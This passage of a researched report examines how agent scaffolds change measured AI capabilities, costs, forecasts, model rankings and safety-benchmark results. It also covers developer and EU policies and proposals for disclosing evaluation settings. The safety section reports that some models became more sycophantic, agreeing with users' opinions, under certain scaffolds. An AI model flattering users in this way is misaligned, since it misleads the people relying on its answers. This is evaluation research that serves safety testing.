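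The rise in token use is harder to dismiss. In one case, a release published a day after its predecessor solved the same 26% of tasks with 52% more tokens. It rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool output. All the changes had passed the project's automatic checks, which test whether the code works but not how the model behaves with it. Mingbird's 625 tests also missed four defects, including a section of the configuration file that the program ignored.

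Growth in token use can reverse the result of a break-even calculation. In Jain's experiment, Luna in its scaffold would lose its advantage over bare Sol if its cost per service rose by 49%. Qwen Code's token use rose by more than that.

Upkeep also lengthens the time a scaffold needs to pay for itself. A scaffold that costs B to build and U a month to maintain, and saves d on each of n accepted results a month, breaks even after B/(nd − U) months. Suppose a scaffold costs $30,000 to build and $5,000 a month to maintain, and saves Jain's 13.3 cents on 100,000 results a month. It breaks even in less than four months. If a price cut on the stronger model halves the saving, breaking even takes 18 months, and the scaffold may well be obsolete by then. Such cuts are common. According to Franzen, GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost at most half as much as their predecessors.

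Developers could catch some regressions by running a benchmark before every release, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the cost deters them. Repeating their own test, which ran each of 50 tasks twice, would take about 56 million tokens, or roughly $110 at GPT-6 Sol's input price, before output charges and caching discounts. A test of that size would easily detect a 52% rise in token use but could miss a 5-point drop in the success rate.

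## What scaffold effects mean for measuring capability and risk

A company that picks the wrong scaffold for its product mostly loses money. But when a developer or government tests whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, the wrong scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### A test score as a lower bound

A model that succeeds in a test can do the task, at least with that scaffold, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different one. Testers want to know the highest value of S(m, h, t) over every scaffold h that someone might realistically use, but each test measures S for only one scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between that highest value and the measured one. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, for example if the scaffold contains the answers or the tester reports the luckiest of many runs, but they usually understate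 it.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gave an early example of a large gap between a model's scores with different scaffolds. With a simple scaffold that provided two command shells and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%. The simple scaffold therefore understated the model's capability by about 29 points, and possibly more, since 62.2% may not be the most the model could achieve.

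Suppose the developer had promised extra security measures for any model that could solve half of these tasks. The model would have scored well below that threshold on the developer's own test, while members of the public were already getting scores above it from the same model without further training.

Which scaffolds matter for assessing risk depends on who might misuse the model. A lone criminal will probably use whatever is public, whereas a government's hackers could spend months building something better. A tester may have only a few weeks before a release, but other people can keep improving scaffolds for as long as the model is available.

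A developer can allow for this by acting at a lower score than the one that worries it, but it is hard to know how much lower. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues' low- and high-effort forecasts differed by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 11 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They think the second gap was smaller because far less work had gone into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap may therefore only mean that few people have tried to build better scaffolds. The gap also may not close as models improve, since the strongest Claude model in Starace's test gained the most from a different scaffold on the harder questions.

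### Equal conditions or best performance

A test can compare models under equal conditions or measure the most a system can do. Running every model in one plain scaffold suits a comparison. To measure the most a system can do, the tester should look for the best scaffold for each model and give it a generous budget. ARC Prize reports the two kinds of measurement separately, as Standard and Provider Adapter results.

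Even when all models run in the same scaffold, it may suit some better than others. Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models. Researchers can use one scaffold and state that the ranking applies only to it, or they can run every model in several scaffolds and report how much the results change.

Neither design is enough to decide whether a model is dangerous. A shared scaffold could rank two models correctly and still leave both far below what a determined user could get from them. A heavily tuned result for one model is little evidence of whether it is better than an untuned rival.

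### Forecasts that mix models and scaffolds

Suppose last year's best model scored 40% in the best scaffold of the time, and this year's scores 60% in a newer one. A forecaster who extends the line expects 80% next year. But if last year's model scores 52% in the new scaffold, then the better model contributed only 8 of the 20 points. Without another equally good improvement in scaffolds, next year's score would be about 68%. (These numbers are invented.)

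Forecasts of time horizons have the same weakness. According to Starace, METR's time-horizon paper reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the others, and the paper treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. If horizons doubled every six months, tuning that made one model's horizon 50% longer would look like three and a half months of progress. METR later compared scaffolds and found little difference between them, so the error in its trend may be small.

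Using the same simple scaffold for every model avoids this confusion but can make a forecast underestimate how quickly scores will rise. Pimpale and colleagues based one forecast on results from their simple scaffold and another on data that included the best public results. They expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% in January 2028 with simple scaffolds and around March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) with the best ones. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in mini-SWE-agent, which is even simpler than the scaffold used for the 2028 forecast.

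The slow forecast was at least 16 months too late, while the fast one was about right. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for models trained to reason at length, and those models later did much of what scaffolds had done for earlier ones. On this benchmark, at least, the best scaffolded scores indicated what later models would achieve with almost no scaffold. Contamination may also have raised the later models' scores, so the pattern needs to be checked on tasks that stayed private.

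People can also credit a scaffold with improvements that came from the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how poor testing choices might together reduce a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. In this illustration, switching to a worse scaffold cuts the score almost in half. But that step also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, so some of the loss comes from the older model.

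### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

If scaffolds shifted every model's score by about the same amount, testers could still trust the models' ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to support this. The study covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and tested whether an agent's results on a selection of tasks could predict its result on the whole benchmark.

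When the agents being predicted used a scaffold that had not been used to select the tasks, the predicted and actual rankings still correlated at 0.92. Predictions of scores were much worse, explaining 65% of the variation, compared with 90% when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time regardless of its scaffold. These figures use the best selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the correlation for new scaffolds was 0.87 and the explained variation was 50%.

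However, each agent in these rankings combines a model with a scaffold, and each new agent still attempts some of the tasks in its own scaffold. The experiment shows that part of a benchmark can stand in for the whole, but it doesn't test whether a model that beats another in one scaffold will also beat it in a different one. Ndzomga suggests that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one, but offers this only as a possible explanation.

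In Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 in the plain loop but above both in the scaffold with three roles. The reversal depends on excluding attempts that an error in Anthropic's interface cut short. If those attempts count as failures, Opus stays behind both models.

Other reported reversals involve small differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and the models' ranking changed with the scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to four tasks, but repeating one test unchanged moved the score by two. Zhang and colleagues cite a search subagent that reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. It reportedly added 2.1 to 2.2 points to each model tested. If those figures apply to these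 two models, the subagent could have reversed their order only if they were almost tied or if only one of them used it.

If model A leads model B by d points in one scaffold, a second scaffold reverses their order only if B gains more than d points relative to A. Rankings of models with very different scores should therefore be fairly stable across scaffolds, but rankings of the leading models are not, because their scores are close. Zhang and colleagues report that the six best models on SWE-bench Pro were within 4.9 points of one another in one standard scaffold.

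Even a stable ranking would be of limited use for judging danger, because the third-best model may still be capable of serious harm. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability. These tests keep only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which saves money and works well for ranking. But they leave out the hardest tasks, where a model's first successes might be the most important warning.

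### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

Scaffolds might also change how safely a model behaves. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on questions about social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and when to refuse a request. The models answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses:

| Condition | Safe responses (%) |
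|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9 |
| ReAct loop | 75.1 |
| Second agent criticises the answer | 75.0 |
| Question split among several workers | 68.6 |

Only the last scaffold made much difference overall, partly by accident. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split up a question, the workers usually didn't see the answer options. On a sample of 200 questions, giving the workers the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

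In a separate experiment, Gringras asked matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the safety questions, the share of safe answers was 5 to 20 points higher in the open-ended form. Within either form, a scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and combined their answers had almost no overall effect. The two forms used different scoring methods, so some of this difference between them may come from the scoring.

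The average effects are small, but the effects on some models and kinds of question are large. When the scaffold split up the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, while the average over five models barely changed. On bias questions where the passage contained the answer, the critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, although the model could still see every option. Further tests kept the number of model calls the same and strengthened the instructions to look for bias. The results suggest that those instructions make models more likely to say the answer can't be determined.

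Gringras tested models' answers to questions. The tests didn't cover agents that can send money or delete files, or dangerous skills such as hacking. They still show why a developer should test a model's behaviour in the scaffold that customers will use. The most important result is the highest score that any realistic scaffold can reach when the test is for dangerous capabilities, and the lowest when it is for safe behaviour, because a model that behaves well in nine products still causes harm if it behaves badly in a tenth.

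### What official policies ask for

Developers have accounted for this problem in their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests with the best scaffolds then available and treated the results of any single round as a lower bound on capability. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

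The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for the most serious risks, which can mean adapting the scaffold, the tools and the amount of computation. Their elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could achieve, as well as the scaffolds and tools expected in ordinary use. They also agree to update their risk report if a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains new tools.

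The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models repeatedly. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, its trend reports treat any one benchmark result as a snapshot and look at how results change across models and elicitation methods.

These are sensible requirements, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met them. Nobody can confirm that a tester matched the best scaffold a criminal might build, because that scaffold may not exist yet. Reassessment also depends on someone noticing the improvement. When a better public scaffold appears, a company can retest its model and, if necessary, restrict access to a model it serves from its own computers, but it can't take back weights it has released.

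### What disclosure would cost

Most published research doesn't give readers enough information to judge how hard the testers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to audit 18,574 papers that evaluate AI models, including the full text of 4,766. They could determine which settings applied for 3,052 of the full-text papers, and only 36 of those (1.2%) reported all of them. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any.

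The audit also found that the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier on a general capability index, somewhat more than the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. This gap mainly reflects the testing of old or cheap models, which is different from the elicitation gap for a single model. The audit assumed that most tests took place 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the median distance was only 3.52 points.

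As a remedy, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist covering settings such as the model version, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make it a condition of grants. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the scaffold is disclosed.

Reporting a short list of settings takes almost no effort, since the researchers chose them. Publishing the whole scaffold is harder because a company may regard it as a trade secret, and a commercial scaffold can change every few days. If the scaffold was used to test for dangerous capabilities, publishing it could also give attackers the tool that made the model dangerous.

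Testing every model in several scaffolds costs even more. Ndzomga's figures imply a median cost of about $800 to run one agent once on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Testing six models in four scaffolds would cost about $19,000, and running each combination three times would cost about $58,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but many university researchers can't.

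A reasonable rule would require everyone to publish the basic settings: the scaffold's name and version, the tools, the limits on time and tokens, the number of attempts, and whether anyone tuned the scaffold on the test tasks. It would also require companies testing for dangerous capabilities to give the full scaffold, in confidence, to a government or independent tester. The rule could leave crossed tests, which run several models with each of several scaffolds, to large developers and public institutes.

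Disclosure doesn't remove the elicitation gap, but also reporting scores after different amounts of work on the scaffold would help testers estimate it. If a model scores 30% after one week of work, 34% after two and 35% after four, more work of the same kind would probably add little. If it instead scores 30%, 38% and 47%, the tester stopped while scores were still rising, and staying below a 50% limit would give very little assurance of safety.
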